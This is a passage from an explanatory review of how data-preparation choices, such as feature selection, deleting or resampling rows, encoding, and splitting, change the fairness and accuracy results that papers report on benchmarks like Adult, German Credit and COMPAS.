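| SelectFpr | −0.01 to +0.10 | −0.01 to 0.00 | −0.01 to 0.00 |
| SelectPercentile | −0.44 to +0.29 | −0.04 to +0.15 | −0.04 to +0.14 |
| Dropping sex | −0.47 to −0.01 | −0.06 to +0.06 | −0.03 to +0.02 |

A search found these extremes, so they are not typical effects. The direction of the effect can change with the data, and logistic regression is far more sensitive than the other two models. On Bank Marketing, SelectPercentile raised the gap by as much as 0.96 with logistic regression but by only 0.11 with each of the other models. No change in the gap on Law School or Student was larger than 0.10. With logistic regression, accuracy fell by at most 2 points under SelectKBest and by 3 to 9 points under SelectPercentile.

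The two largest falls on Adult, 0.47 and 0.44, are less impressive than they look because F1 scores also fell, by 0.65 and 0.50. The models had probably almost stopped predicting high incomes.

Monjezi and colleagues conclude that SelectFpr is more robust than the other rules. This is probably because it removes so few columns. In a table with as many rows as Adult, a correlation of about 0.009 is statistically significant, so nearly every column passes.

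The exact sizes of these changes are doubtful. According to the paper's text, dropping sex lowered the gap by 0.13 on one generated version of Adult and raised it by 0.09 on another, but neither figure is in its table. The printed formula for the true positive rate divides by everyone in a group instead of only its high earners. If the code does the same, the gap partly reflects the difference in base rates between groups.

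### Searching for the smallest gap

A program can try whole subsets of columns and measure the gap each produces, instead of scoring columns one at a time. Rehman, Nadeem and Malik (2022) did this on Adult and German Credit in *Fair Feature Subset Selection using Multiobjective Genetic Algorithm*. They wrote each subset as a string of zeros and ones, with one digit per column. Their program started with 40 random strings and trained a model on each subset. It then favoured the strings with the smallest gaps, recombined them and flipped a few digits at random to produce the next generation. A second version also selected for a high F1 score.

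The table gives results for Adult, with sex as the protected attribute. XGBoost is a popular program for boosted decision trees.

| Model and subset | Columns | Accuracy | F1 score | Demographic parity difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, all columns | 14 | 87% | 0.711 | 0.177 |
| XGBoost, smallest gap | 2 | 76% | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Logistic regression, all columns | 14 | 80% | 0.466 | 0.108 |
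| Logistic regression, smallest gap | 7 | 76% | 0.118 | 0.009 |
| Support vector machine, all columns | 14 | 79% | 0.260 | 0.020 |
| Support vector machine, smallest gap | 6 | 76% | 0.0004 | 0.0003 |
| Support vector machine, highest F1 score | 4 | not given | 0.560 | 0.180 |

The subsets with the smallest gaps reach 76% accuracy, the same as the constant predictor, and two of the three have F1 scores close to zero. The search narrowed the gaps by choosing columns that are almost useless for predicting income. It always kept sex in the subset, so the XGBoost model with two columns used sex and one other column. That model still had almost no gap because it predicted a high income for hardly anyone. Rehman and colleagues nevertheless take the search's results as proof that the genetic algorithm is effective.

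When the columns were cut from 14 to four, the support vector machine's F1 score more than doubled and its gap became nine times as large. XGBoost also got its highest F1 score with fewer columns (ten), but its gap stayed at 0.177. Removing columns therefore has no fixed effect on the gap, even within one dataset.

All these figures come from the same held-out data that guided the search, and the paper describes no separate test set, so the smallest gaps would probably be larger on new people. In the German Credit results, the protected attribute is sex, which the file doesn't reliably record. The subset with the smallest gap for logistic regression also has 70% accuracy and a gap of zero, the same as a model that accepts everyone.

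Ling, Xu and colleagues (2023) give a better example on German Credit, with age as the protected attribute. They ran six existing selection methods designed to find the label's Markov blanket, the smallest set of columns that makes every other column uninformative about the label. In theory there is only one such set, but the methods rely on statistical tests, which can give different results on 1,000 loans. They then trained a logistic regression on each selection and scored it by ten-fold cross-validation.

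| Selection method | Accuracy | Demographic parity difference |
|---|---|---|
| CFS | 72.7% | 0.108 |
| BAMB | 72.8% | 0.141 |
| PCMB | 72.8% | 0.166 |
| STMB | 72.4% | 0.221 |
| MMMB | 72.9% | 0.256 |
| HITONMB | 72.8% | 0.257 |

The accuracies are within half a point of each other, but the largest gap is more than twice the smallest. Accuracy alone would therefore give a researcher no reason to prefer CFS over HITONMB. Ling and colleagues seem to have selected the columns using the full dataset before splitting it, so the test rows weren't entirely unseen. With so few young borrowers, chance could also account for a difference of several points, but probably not 15.

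### Choosing columns by cause

Galhotra, Shanmugam and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Feature Selection for Algorithmic Fairness*, choose columns by their relation to the protected attribute. A researcher first names some columns as admissible, meaning that the protected attribute may legitimately affect the prediction through them. The program, SeqSel, then tests each remaining column X and keeps it if it passes either of two tests:

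$$X \perp A \mid D' \;\text{ for some } D' \subseteq D \qquad \text{or} \qquad X \perp Y \mid D \cup C$$

The sign ⊥ means "is statistically independent of". D is the set of admissible columns, and C is the set of columns that passed the first test. A column passes the first test if it contains no information about the protected attribute beyond what some of the admissible columns contain. It passes the second if it adds nothing to the prediction of the label, so an ideal model would ignore it.

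On Adult, Galhotra and colleagues treated sex as the protected attribute and weekly hours, occupation, age and education as admissible attributes. The relationship column should fail both tests, because among people with the same hours, occupation, age and education, the values "husband" and "wife" still indicate sex, and being married still helps to predict the label.

They scored their models on test data with a measure that is zero if the predictions contain no information about the protected attribute once the admissible columns are known. On German Credit, where they protected age, the value was 0.018 for the labels and 0.002 for the predictions. On Adult, it was 0.03 for the labels and 0.01 for the predictions. The paper concludes that the predictions were independent of the protected attribute on every dataset, but on Adult about a third of the dependence remained.

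The result also depends on which columns the researcher treats as admissible. Ling and colleagues object that there are no clear criteria for this, and that a column can be fair under one choice and unfair under another. For example, papers disagree about weekly hours in Adult, and no statistical test can settle the disagreement. Galhotra and colleagues admit the hours, so a gap that arises because women work shorter hours doesn't count against the model. *Optimal Pre-Processing to Achieve Fairness and Its Relationship with Total Variation Barycenter* (2021) instead attributes such differences partly to cultural norms that it says forecasts shouldn't reflect, and it alters the hours to make men and women look alike.

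Another weakness of SeqSel is its accuracy on German Credit. Galhotra and colleagues report 73% to 76%, depending on how strict the tests were, but their test set had only 200 loans, so the margin of error is about 6 points. When Ling and colleagues retested SeqSel with logistic regression, its accuracy was 69.8%, no better than accepting everyone. Their own method, which needs no admissible columns, had the same accuracy and a smaller gap (0.012 compared with 0.072).

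### Papers that use different columns

Researchers also remove columns by hand, so papers that use Adult often work with different versions of the table. *ProxiMix* (2024), which proposes a fairness intervention, lists 12 attributes. *Where to Intervene?* (Angelozzi and Arcolezi, 2026) benchmarks interventions on artificial data generated to protect privacy. It uses 10 attributes, groups ages and hours into bins, and replaces countries with continents.

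| Version of Adult | Attributes | Difference from the original |
|---|---|---|
| UCI | 14 | None |
| *ProxiMix* | 12 | No survey weight or country of origin |
| Angelozzi and Arcolezi | 10 | No survey weight, numeric education, capital gains or capital losses |
| AI Fairness 360, coarse version | 4 | Only age, education, sex and race |
| *Optimal Pre-Processing* | 2 | Only weekly hours and years of education, with sex used to define the groups |

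The number of columns can be misleading. *Transport-based Counterfactual Models* (2021) reports 36 because it counts them after one-hot encoding. *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (2026) changes the task by using age as the label instead of income, because its method predicts numbers.

Gaps measured on different versions can't be compared directly. Dropping the survey weight probably changes little. Dropping capital gains is likely to lower true positive rates, possibly by different amounts for men and women. A version without relationship or marital status lacks the strongest proxies for sex.

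Suppose one paper reports a gap of 0.18 using 14 columns, and another reports a gap of 0.10 after an intervention, using 10 columns. The intervention may have narrowed the gap, or the gap may already have been smaller with 10 columns. Rehman and colleagues' results show that the effect of removing columns depends on the model, so no fixed adjustment can correct for the difference. Researchers can rerun both methods on the same columns only if the papers list them.

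## What happens when records are dropped, resampled or encoded differently?

The full Adult dataset has 48,842 rows, but papers that use it also report 47,621, 46,443, 45,222 and other totals. Most of these differences come from how researchers treat the 3,620 rows with missing values and whether they use the training file, the test file or both.

### The sizes of Adult

The donors' *uci census codebook* reports 45,222 complete rows, 30,162 in the training file and 15,060 in the test file. These counts are enough to work out which rows the other totals include.

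| Rows | What they appear to be | Above $50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 48,842 | All rows | 23.9% |
| 47,621 | All training rows and the complete test rows | 24.2% |
| 46,443 | Complete training rows and all test rows | 24.4% |
| 45,222 | All complete rows | 24.8% |
| 32,561 | All training rows | 24.1% |
| 30,162 | Complete training rows | 24.9% |

Angelozzi and Arcolezi report 47,621 rows after removing every row with a missing value, which should have left 45,222. Their total equals the number of rows in the full training file plus the complete rows in the test file, so the incomplete training rows probably stayed in. This can happen if a copy of the dataset marks missing values with question marks in the training file and empty cells in the test file, because the usual command for deleting incomplete rows removes only rows with empty cells.

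*Be Intentional About Fairness!* (Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues, 2025) uses 46,443 rows without giving a reason. That number equals the training rows with no missing values plus every row in the test file. The paper's count of 15,203 women also matches this combination, with 9,782 in those training rows and 5,421 in the test file.

A smaller difference is that one OpenML copy of the UCI Machine Learning Repository's file lacks 52 rows because its uploader deleted duplicates.

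The base rates in the table are all within one percentage point of each other, so the versions don't differ greatly. But dropping the incomplete rows lowers the constant predictor's accuracy from 76.1% to 75.2%, so a paper that claims a one-point improvement over a published accuracy needs to have used the same rows.

### Deleting incomplete rows

OpenML lists 6,465 missing values in the 3,620 incomplete rows, so many of these rows lack more than one entry, usually both type of employer and occupation. The people in incomplete rows also have lower incomes than the other people in Adult. The table uses Valentim and colleagues' counts to compare the people in the training file with those who remain after the incomplete rows are deleted.

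| | All rows | Complete rows | Share deleted | High incomes among the deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 21,790 | 20,380 | 6.5% | 18.9% |
| Women | 10,771 | 9,782 | 9.2% | 6.8% |

If a group has base rate r, and a researcher deletes a share d of its members whose own base rate is r_del, the group's new base rate is

$$r' = r + \frac{d}{1-d}\,(r - r_{del})$$

Deletion raises the men's base rate by 0.8 points and the women's by 0.4, and the overall base rate in the training file rises from 24.08% to 24.89%. The gap between the sexes widens from 0.196 to 0.200, which makes the data look slightly less fair, but the ratio of the women's base rate to the men's also rises, from 0.358 to 0.362, which makes the data look slightly fairer. Both changes are small, and the change in the gap is less than half the gap's margin of sampling error, which is about 0.009.

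Deleting these rows removes some information. Only 14% of the incomplete training rows describe people with high incomes, compared with 25% of the complete ones, so a missing entry helps to predict income. A researcher can keep this information by treating "missing" as a separate category. Filling each gap with the most common value loses it, because someone with no recorded employer then becomes indistinguishable from a private-sector employee.

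Deletion can matter more in other datasets. Biswas and Rajan (2021), in *Fair Preprocessing*, warn that removing incomplete rows introduces bias, but their examples come from the Titanic passenger list, where 20.2% of rows are incomplete, compared with 7.4% in Adult. Two programs that deleted those rows shifted predictions between men and women more than two that filled in the missing values. The programs also differed in other ways, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of deletion.

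### Filters on who counts

Researchers also drop whole rows when they decide whom a prediction task is about. In *Smallset Timelines*, Lucchesi, Kuhnert and colleagues (2022) tested such a decision on 2015 data from the American Community Survey, the source of ACSIncome. ACSIncome's default filter sets nearly the same conditions on age, income and working hours as Adult's. Lucchesi and colleagues removed the income and hours conditions, arguing that people who didn't work or who lost money are still valid cases for an income prediction.

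In California, this increased the number of people in the table from 187,475 to 299,619. The share of women with incomes above $36,000 fell from 43.8% to 29.4%, although nobody's income had changed.

This change is much larger than the one from dropping Adult's incomplete rows because, in the formula for deletion, both the share removed and its difference from the rest are large here and small in Adult. The default filter removes 43% of the women in the broader table, and only about 10% of those removed have incomes above $36,000, presumably in many cases from pensions or investments.

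The effect on models is less clear. Lucchesi and colleagues trained logistic regressions in three states under four combinations of filter and cut-off. The demographic parity difference varied significantly across these combinations in California, but not in Connecticut or Utah. In Utah, the equal opportunity difference at the $50,000 cut-off differed significantly from those in the other three combinations. Most of these comparisons change both the filter and the cut-off, so they can't isolate the filter's effect.

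Someone who downloads Adult can't repeat this experiment on it, because the people its filter excluded aren't in the file.

### Undersampling

Adult has about three low incomes for every high one, so some researchers use random undersampling to even out the labels before training.

Valentim and colleagues ran an early controlled study of data preparation. They used Adult's training file, with sex as the protected attribute, and 700 German Credit loans, with age, split at 25, as the protected attribute. They trained decision trees and ten-tree random forests with and without the protected attribute, and scored each combination by five-fold cross-validation, repeated with 30 random seeds.

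They compared leaving the data unchanged with three kinds of undersampling, which balanced the labels, the two groups, or all four combinations of group and label. The next table gives the average result each would have on the full training data, calculated from their counts.

| Balanced by | Adult rows | Gap | Ratio | German Credit rows | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 32,561 | 0.196 | 0.36 | 700 | 0.129 | 0.82 |
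| Label | 15,682 | 0.302 | 0.48 | 420 | 0.141 | 0.73 |
| Group | 21,542 | 0.196 | 0.36 | 210 | 0.129 | 0.82 |
| Group and label | 4,716 | 0 | 1 | 172 | 0 | 1 |

Balancing the labels widens Adult's gap by half before anyone trains a model. It multiplies every group's odds of the favourable label by the same factor k, which changes a base rate r to

$$r' = \frac{k\,r}{1 - r + k\,r}$$

Resampling Adult to equal class sizes multiplies each group's odds of the favourable label by 3.15, which raises the base rate from 31% to 58% for men and from 11% to 28% for women. The difference between the two rates grows, but the ratio of women's rate to men's moves closer to 1. In German Credit the favourable label is the more common one, so balancing the classes multiplies the odds by 0.43. The difference between groups again grows, but here the ratio falls, dropping below the 80% threshold.

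The models behaved in much the same way. On Adult, Valentim and colleagues found that balancing the labels gave the worst results by the demographic parity difference, but by the ratio it was better than leaving the data alone. On German Credit it tended to be worst by every measure. They also used the normalised prejudice index, which measures how much a person's group reveals about the prediction:

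$$\frac{I(\hat{Y}; A)}{\sqrt{H(\hat{Y})\,H(A)}}$$

Here I is the information that the prediction and the protected attribute share, and H is the uncertainty in each. The index is 0 if the prediction and the attribute are unrelated. Balancing the labels was the worst choice on Adult by this measure too.

Balancing all four combinations removes the gap from the training data, yet the models still predicted high incomes more often for men. They had to make predictions for people whose real incomes differed by sex. If a model has the same true positive rate and false positive rate for both sexes, its demographic parity difference is

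$$(TPR - FPR) \times (r_{men} - r_{women})$$

With rates of 80% and 20%, that is 0.6 × 0.196, or about 0.12.

Undersampling also affected how well the models predicted. On Adult, balancing the labels lowered accuracy but gave the best F1 scores, because the models found more of the high earners. On German Credit, the models did best without undersampling. Balancing all four combinations would leave only 172 loans to train on, and fewer within cross-validation.

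### When removing sex widens the gap

Valentim and colleagues found that removing the protected attribute generally made predictions fairer on both datasets, with little effect on performance. On Adult, however, removing it made predictions less fair when the training data were balanced by both sex and income. The researchers suspected that other columns linked to sex were responsible, but left testing this for later work.

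The counts suggest a more specific reason. Balancing all four combinations multiplies women's odds of a high income by 8.1 and men's by only 2.3. In the balanced sample, a woman is therefore often more likely to have a high income than a man with the same job, education and marital status. Only a model with the sex column can learn this and give women higher scores, which partly offsets the effect of columns such as relationship.

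Even when sex was not an input, none of Valentim and colleagues' models on Adult passed the 80% threshold, while most of those on German Credit did. Random forests usually predicted better than single trees but had larger gaps, and Valentim and colleagues suggest that complexity may harm fairness. A simpler explanation is that a more accurate model reproduces more of the gap in the labels, which makes it less fair on all three of their measures.

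### Integer codes and one-hot columns

Researchers usually turn categories into numbers in one of two ways. Integer encoding gives each category a number in a single column, while one-hot encoding gives each its own yes-or-no column. Integer encoding can distort a logistic regression, which gives each column a single weight. If three types of employer are coded 1, 2 and 3, the model has to treat the change from the first to the second as having the same effect as the change from the second to the third.

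Valentim and colleagues compared integer and one-hot encoding, but their two versions of Adult differ in more than the encoding. In both versions, they first divided each numeric column into four bins. In the integer version, they then deleted incomplete rows and merged categories with fewer than 50 people. In the one-hot version, they kept the incomplete rows and recorded a missing value as zeros in all of that attribute's columns. The base rate is 24.89% in the integer version and 24.08% in the one-hot version. A difference between their models could come from the encoding, the deleted rows or the merged categories.

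The paper describes most of the differences on Adult as negligible, and which encoding did better depended on the measure and the model. German Credit allows a cleaner comparison because it has no missing values, but the paper contradicts itself on that dataset. The results section reports that one-hot encoding tends to give fairer predictions, while the discussion favors integer encoding.

The experiment is also a weak test of the usual objection to integer codes, which is that they impose an order on categories that have none. Valentim and colleagues chose software whose decision trees can handle categories directly, so the trees may have treated the integers as unordered names.

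Biswas and Rajan found stronger effects on German Credit and the Titanic data, where integer codes shifted predictions between groups compared with one-hot encoding. In one Titanic program, the encoded column was the passenger's surname, with 667 different values among 891 people. Integer codes put these surnames in an arbitrary order, which illustrates what can go wrong, but neither Adult nor German Credit has a column of names.

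### Preparation steps in working programs

Unlike Valentim and colleagues, who designed their own experiment, Biswas and Rajan studied programs that other people had written. They collected 37, mostly from the data science site Kaggle, for five datasets that include Adult and German Credit. To measure the effect of a preparation step, they removed it (or replaced it, if the program couldn't run without it), retrained the model and compared its predictions with the original model's on the same test data. They averaged the results of ten runs.

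For demographic parity, the effect of a step is

$$\frac{F_u - U_u}{n_u} - \frac{F_p - U_p}{n_p}$$

where u is the disadvantaged group, p is the other group and n is a group's size. F counts the people whose prediction becomes favourable because of the step, and U counts those whose prediction becomes unfavourable. This equals the gap with the step minus the gap without it.

A step can therefore count as "biased" even when it makes the final result fairer. In one German Credit program, choosing the best columns changed the prediction from good to bad for 1.1% of "women" and 3.6% of "men", an effect of 0.025 in favour of women. Biswas and Rajan call the step biased towards women, although it helped to bring the overall gap close to zero. (These groups come from the dataset's unreliable sex column.)

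Biswas and Rajan also tested common data preparation steps one at a time on plain classifiers, using every dataset except Titanic. Resampling had the largest effects and increased bias on three of the four datasets. They tried undersampling and SMOTE, a method that adds artificial rows to the smaller class by combining similar existing ones. Neither reliably helped, and using both together didn't solve the problem on German Credit.

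One German Credit model trained on undersampled data was right for only 60% of borrowers, ten percentage points below the accuracy of accepting everyone. The lower accuracy isn't necessarily a fault, because balancing the labels makes a model refuse more people, and the dataset's cost matrix treats accepting a bad borrower as worse than refusing a good one. But the model makes very different decisions from one trained on the original loans.

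Scaling, which puts numeric columns on a common range, usually had little effect. It hardly affects decision trees, but a nearest-neighbour classifier labels people by their similarity to others, and scaling determines how much a year of age counts towards that similarity compared with one Deutsche Mark of credit. In one nearest-neighbour program for German Credit, scaling had one of the largest effects of any step in the study.

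Biswas and Rajan suggest using these effects to correct a program, for example by choosing a scaling method that pushes the gap in the opposite direction from undersampling. They demonstrate this on German Credit with seven methods and 300 test loans per run. Most differences between the methods are only a few percentage points, so the best method may not remain the best on new borrowers. They acknowledge that results vary more between runs on this dataset than on Adult.

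### Which steps usually matter

Resampling by label and filtering people by work or income are the steps most likely to change a result, because they can move base rates by ten percentage points or more. Deleting Adult's incomplete rows usually matters little, as does stratification, which keeps the share of each label equal across cross-validation folds. Valentim and colleagues found that stratification had almost no effect on Adult and a minor one on German Credit. The effects of encoding and scaling depend on the model, and the evidence is too mixed to recommend one encoding method for decision trees.

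Researchers can easily check the effect of deleting or filtering records by counting the people in each combination of group and label before and after. These counts aren't enough to check resampling. Valentim and colleagues' balanced training data had no gap between groups, and the gap reappeared only when they tested the models on people they hadn't resampled.

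## Does data preparation change which method looks best?

A paper that proposes a fairness intervention usually claims that the intervention works better than older ones. Preparing the data differently doesn't affect that claim if it changes every method's score by about the same amount. But it can also change the ranking of the methods, or even reverse the paper's conclusion.

The table gives hypothetical gaps between groups after two interventions, A and B. Suppose a difference of less than 0.03 between the interventions could be due to chance.

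| Preparation | Gap after A | Gap after B | Change from the first preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.04 | 0.10 | |
| Second | 0.09 | 0.15 | Scores move, but A still leads |
| Third | 0.08 | 0.07 | The ranking moves, but the difference is too small to mean anything |
| Fourth | 0.11 | 0.05 | The conclusion reverses, and B is clearly better |

### What papers disclose

Readers can tell whether two papers used the same data preparation only if both describe it. In their audit of data practices, Simson and colleagues checked 280 experiments in 142 publications, counting each use of a dataset in a publication as one experiment. Three annotators searched the papers, appendices and any code they could find to judge whether a reader could work out which label, columns and protected attributes were used.

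Of the 280 experiments, 262 involved predicting a label. Papers documented the columns less well than the label or the protected attribute. They gave too little information about the columns for 98 experiments, and for another 34 a reader who knew the dataset would have to guess. Together, these are half of the total. The label was unclear in 41 experiments and the protected attribute in 23.

Readers could answer most of these questions by checking the code, but the annotators found code for only 108 of the 280 experiments (39%). They didn't count code that implemented a new method without reproducing the paper's experiments.

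The publications date from 2014 to June 2021, so documentation may have improved since. Simson and colleagues also looked at fairness papers from two 2023 conferences. Adult was still the most used dataset, with 13 uses, followed by Folktables (the collection that includes ACSIncome) with 10. This later check covered which datasets and protected attributes the papers used, but not how well the papers documented them.

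### Merged and dropped groups in COMPAS

The COMPAS file has six categories for race: African-American, Asian, Caucasian, Hispanic, Native American and Other. Of the 69 audited publications that used it, 59 gave enough information to show what they did with these categories. Only one kept all six, 38 dropped some people from the data, and 20 kept everyone but merged groups.

In 53 of the 59 publications, just two groups were left, most often because researchers had kept only African-American and Caucasian defendants. Only the one publication that used the full data treated Asian or Native American defendants as separate groups.

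Dropping a group means the experiment can't show how a method treats its members. Merging keeps them in the data but can hide the same information. If n is a group's size and r is the rate being measured, the merged group's rate is

$$\frac{\sum_g n_g r_g}{\sum_g n_g}$$

Suppose a model wrongly labels 40% of a group of 3,000 people as likely to reoffend, and 80% of a group of 30. If the groups are merged, the rate is 40.4%, so an intervention could fail the smaller group completely and still come first in a comparison.

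Simson and colleagues suspect that researchers reduce the data to two groups partly because this makes many methods easier to use and partly because it makes methods easier to compare. They accept that results for very small groups are unstable, but recommend reporting those results with a measure of uncertainty instead of leaving the groups out.

Some comparisons are impossible because none of the 36 datasets in the audit recorded religion or belief. Three recorded disability or health conditions, but no experiment used these as protected attributes.

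### Seven versions of Bank Marketing

The most direct test of whether data preparation changes how methods rank comes from Simson and colleagues, who used the Bank Marketing dataset rather than Adult or German Credit. The task in that dataset is to predict whether a client will open a term deposit after a sales call.

Nine publications in their audit used this dataset. They differed in which of two official files they used, whether they treated age, job or marital status as the protected attribute, and how they divided age into two groups. These choices alone produced seven versions of the data. The count does not include differences in the other columns, so the real number may be higher.

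Simson and colleagues trained a logistic regression and 12 models from AutoGluon, a program that trains many standard models automatically, on each version. They averaged the results over ten splits into training and test data, then ranked the models by F1 score and by the gap between groups. They call this gap the equalized odds difference, but the formula in their appendix uses only true positive rates, so it is the equal opportunity difference.

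They compared the rankings using Spearman's rank correlation. For n models, where d is the difference between a model's two ranks, it is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

The correlation is 1 if two rankings are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Here are four hypothetical rankings of five models:

| Model | First ranking | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
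| A | 1 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| D | 4 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| E | 5 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Correlation with the first ranking | | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |

In the second ranking, two pairs of neighbours swap places, so the squared differences add up to 4 and the correlation is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. The other two rankings both have a correlation of zero with the first ranking, although A falls to last place in one and stays first in the other. A correlation near zero therefore means that one ranking barely helps predict the other, but it doesn't show that the top-ranked method changed.

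On Bank Marketing, model rankings by F1 score had an average correlation of 0.747 between versions, compared with 0.04 for rankings by the gap. In one run, the second-best model by the gap on one version was the second-worst on another. A researcher would therefore make similar choices on most versions when looking for the most accurate model, but not when looking for the fairest.

Rankings by the demographic parity difference were more stable. Simson and colleagues attribute this to sample size, because the true positive rate is calculated from only part of the test data. They repeated the experiment with algorithms designed for fairness and again found unstable rankings when they compared the groups' rates of favourable predictions.

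The correlation of 0.04 probably overstates the effect of ordinary data preparation, because some versions differ in the protected attribute. A model that treats young and old clients alike may still treat married and single clients differently. In that case the ranking changes because the researcher is comparing different groups of clients.

Chance may also have changed the models' rankings, because the differences in the gap were small. The best and worst models on a version differed by only 0.10 on average, compared with 0.20 for the F1 score. Simson and colleagues don't report how well rankings from different splits of the same version correlate. If that correlation were also low, preparation would explain little of the instability. Either way, a fairness ranking from one paper on Bank Marketing is a poor guide to the ranking in another.

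### Different splits, different gaps

*A comparative study of fairness-enhancing interventions in machine learning* (Friedler, Scheidegger and colleagues, 2018) tested the effect of the train-test split more directly. The researchers compared four interventions and several ordinary classifiers on five datasets, including Adult and German Credit. They ran every method on the same ten random splits, each using two thirds of the rows for training.

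No method was both fairer and more accurate than the others on every dataset. Results also varied a great deal between train-test splits, which Friedler and colleagues believed nobody had reported before. On Adult, with sex as the protected attribute, an intervention by Zafar and colleagues seemed to offer perhaps the best balance between accuracy and fairness. But the ratio of women's to men's favourable predictions varied so much between splits that Friedler and colleagues thought the intervention might be a less desirable choice.

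This variation doesn't necessarily change the ranking. If one split is hard for every method, all their scores get worse together. For two methods A and B tested on the same splits,

$$\operatorname{Var}(A-B) = \operatorname{Var}(A) + \operatorname{Var}(B) - 2\operatorname{Cov}(A,B)$$

so the difference between them can be steady even when both scores vary widely. To find out, a researcher has to compare the methods within each split and count how often each one wins. Averages and standard deviations for each method, which Friedler and colleagues plot for Adult, aren't enough.

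Friedler and colleagues also changed how they encoded the protected attribute, using either all its categories or just two. They tested both encodings with an intervention by Feldman and colleagues that adjusts each column to have the same distribution in every group. Support vector machines were consistently more accurate with two categories, while the other models' accuracy hardly changed. The encoding affected the fairness results less than it affected accuracy.

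*FFB* (2023), a benchmark of methods that intervene during training, lists accuracies that differ between papers. It warns that small differences in how data is prepared or split can significantly affect performance.

### How much of a gap comes from chance?

Even with a fixed test set, a model's results depend on which people it was trained on. To measure this, Cooper, Lee and colleagues (*Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, 2023) trained 101 models, each on a random sample drawn with replacement from the same training rows. They compared the models' predictions for each person in the test data, and repeated this for ten train/test splits.

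They define self-consistency as the chance that two of these models agree about a person. If B₀ of the B models predict one label and B₁ predict the other, it is

$$1 - \frac{2B_0B_1}{B(B-1)}$$

Self-consistency is 1 if all the models agree and about 0.5 if they are evenly divided. The following table shows the share of people with a self-consistency below 0.75, meaning at least 15 of the 101 models disagreed with the majority.

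| Dataset and group | Logistic regression | Decision trees |
|---|---|---|
| Adult, women | 1.8% | 18.2% |
| Adult, men | 4.4% | 37.7% |
| German Credit, women | 20.8% | 65.2% |
| German Credit, men | 21.2% | 65.2% |

For about two thirds of German Credit borrowers, then, a decision tree's prediction depends heavily on which rows it was trained on. On Adult, the models' predictions differ more for men, probably because more men have incomes that are hard to classify as above or below $50,000. Cooper and colleagues used the corrected German Credit data and dropped everyone whose sex can't be determined from it, which left only 690 loans.

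Chance explains very little of the demographic parity difference on Adult. On average, the logistic regressions predicted high incomes for 26.5% of men and 8.2% of women, with standard deviations of only 0.5 and 0.3 points across splits. On German Credit, they accepted 88.8% of women and 80.0% of men, with standard deviations of 4.7 and 3.3 points. If the two groups' results vary independently, the 8.8-point gap has a standard deviation of almost 6 points, so it could easily be due to chance.

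Cooper and colleagues suggest a much stronger conclusion, that many fairness interventions are unnecessary. They report that most fairness benchmarks are close to fair before any intervention, though Adult is one of two exceptions.

The printed error rates don't support this. In the tables, each group's false positive and false negative rates add up to its total error rate. They would if both were shares of everyone in the group, but not under the paper's own definitions, which divide false positives by the number of people with the unfavourable label and false negatives by the number with the favourable one.

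The usual rates can be calculated from the other figures. Logistic regression predicted high incomes for 8.2% of the women in Adult. False positives made up 2.3% of all the women, so 5.9% were correctly identified high earners. Another 5.5% were high earners whom the model missed, which means it missed 48% of high-earning women (5.5 out of 11.4). The same calculation gives 38% for men. The model therefore missed a larger share of high-earning women than of high-earning men, even though the printed figure is lower for women (5.5%) than for men (12.2%).

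The next table applies this correction to all three datasets, using logistic regression. The gaps are in percentage points, and the COMPAS groups are white and non-white defendants.

| Dataset | False positives, as printed | False positives, usual rate | False negatives, as printed | False negatives, usual rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 4.7 | 8 | 6.7 | 10 |
| German Credit | 0.7 | 22 | 1.6 | 3 |
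| COMPAS | 2.1 | 8 | 2.4 | 16 |

COMPAS is far from fair by the usual rates. The 22-point gap on German Credit is very uncertain because the reduced dataset contains only 25 women with bad loans, but it isn't evidence of fairness.

Neither the disagreement between models nor the total error rate depends on these rates, so the finding that models disagree still stands. On COMPAS, one of 1,010 random forests had an error rate 9 percentage points higher for non-white than for white defendants, while the average difference was 1 point. A researcher who trained only that forest could report a large gap and then credit an intervention with removing it, when retraining alone would probably have removed it too.

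### Multiverse analysis

One way to deal with so many choices is to try them all, an approach called multiverse analysis. An analyst lists the defensible options for each decision, runs the analysis with every combination (called a universe) and reports the full range of results. Psychology researchers introduced the method after many published findings had failed to replicate.

In *One Model Many Scores*, Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2023) adapted this method to fairness research. They used ACSPublicCoverage, another task from the Folktables collection, in which models predict whether people under 65 with incomes below $30,000 have public health insurance. They chose it over Adult partly because Adult's income cut-off is arbitrary.

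They listed nine decisions about the model and its data:

| Decision | Options |
|---|---|
| Leave out race, sex, both or neither | 4 |
| Keep or drop small racial groups | 5 |
| Scale numeric columns | 2 |
| Bin age | 4 |
| Bin income | 4 |
| Use one-hot or integer encoding | 2 |
| Type of model | 4 |
| How to balance the split | 4 |
| Cut-off for the favourable prediction | 3 |

Multiplying these numbers gives 61,440 universes. The method calculates accuracy and fairness for each one, then estimates how much each decision contributes to the variation across them. This can reveal interactions that testing one step at a time would miss, such as a type of binning that matters only for logistic regression.

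The range of results depends on which options the analyst counts as defensible. Adding a poor option can widen the range, while leaving out a common one can make a result look more robust than it is. Some decisions also change what the model is for. For example, a different cut-off can give far more people the favourable prediction, so a large effect from the cut-off doesn't show that the result is sensitive to data preparation. The analyst should report such decisions separately.

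### Choosing a favourable result

The same freedom lets an author try many combinations and publish only the best result. In its second part, *One Model Many Scores* keeps the model fixed and varies only the evaluation. It uses two ways to group people by race, two ways to handle small groups and seven choices of which people to test the model on, such as everyone, only residents of Los Angeles or everyone except non-citizens, which gives 28 possible fairness scores for one model. The paper finds large differences between these scores and calls deliberately choosing a good one "fairness hacking".

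For example, suppose that among people with the favourable label, a model correctly identifies 60% of White people, 50% of Black people and 70% of Asian people. The largest gap between the three groups is 20 points. If equally many Black and Asian people have the favourable label, merging those two groups gives a combined rate of 60% and removes the gap, even though the model's predictions are the same.

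Choosing the best of many results can also make an ineffective intervention appear to work. Suppose an intervention has no effect, but the measured gap varies by chance with a standard deviation of 4 points. The best of 28 independent results would then show an improvement of about 8 points on average. In practice, the 28 results come from overlapping groups of people, so the apparent improvement would be smaller.

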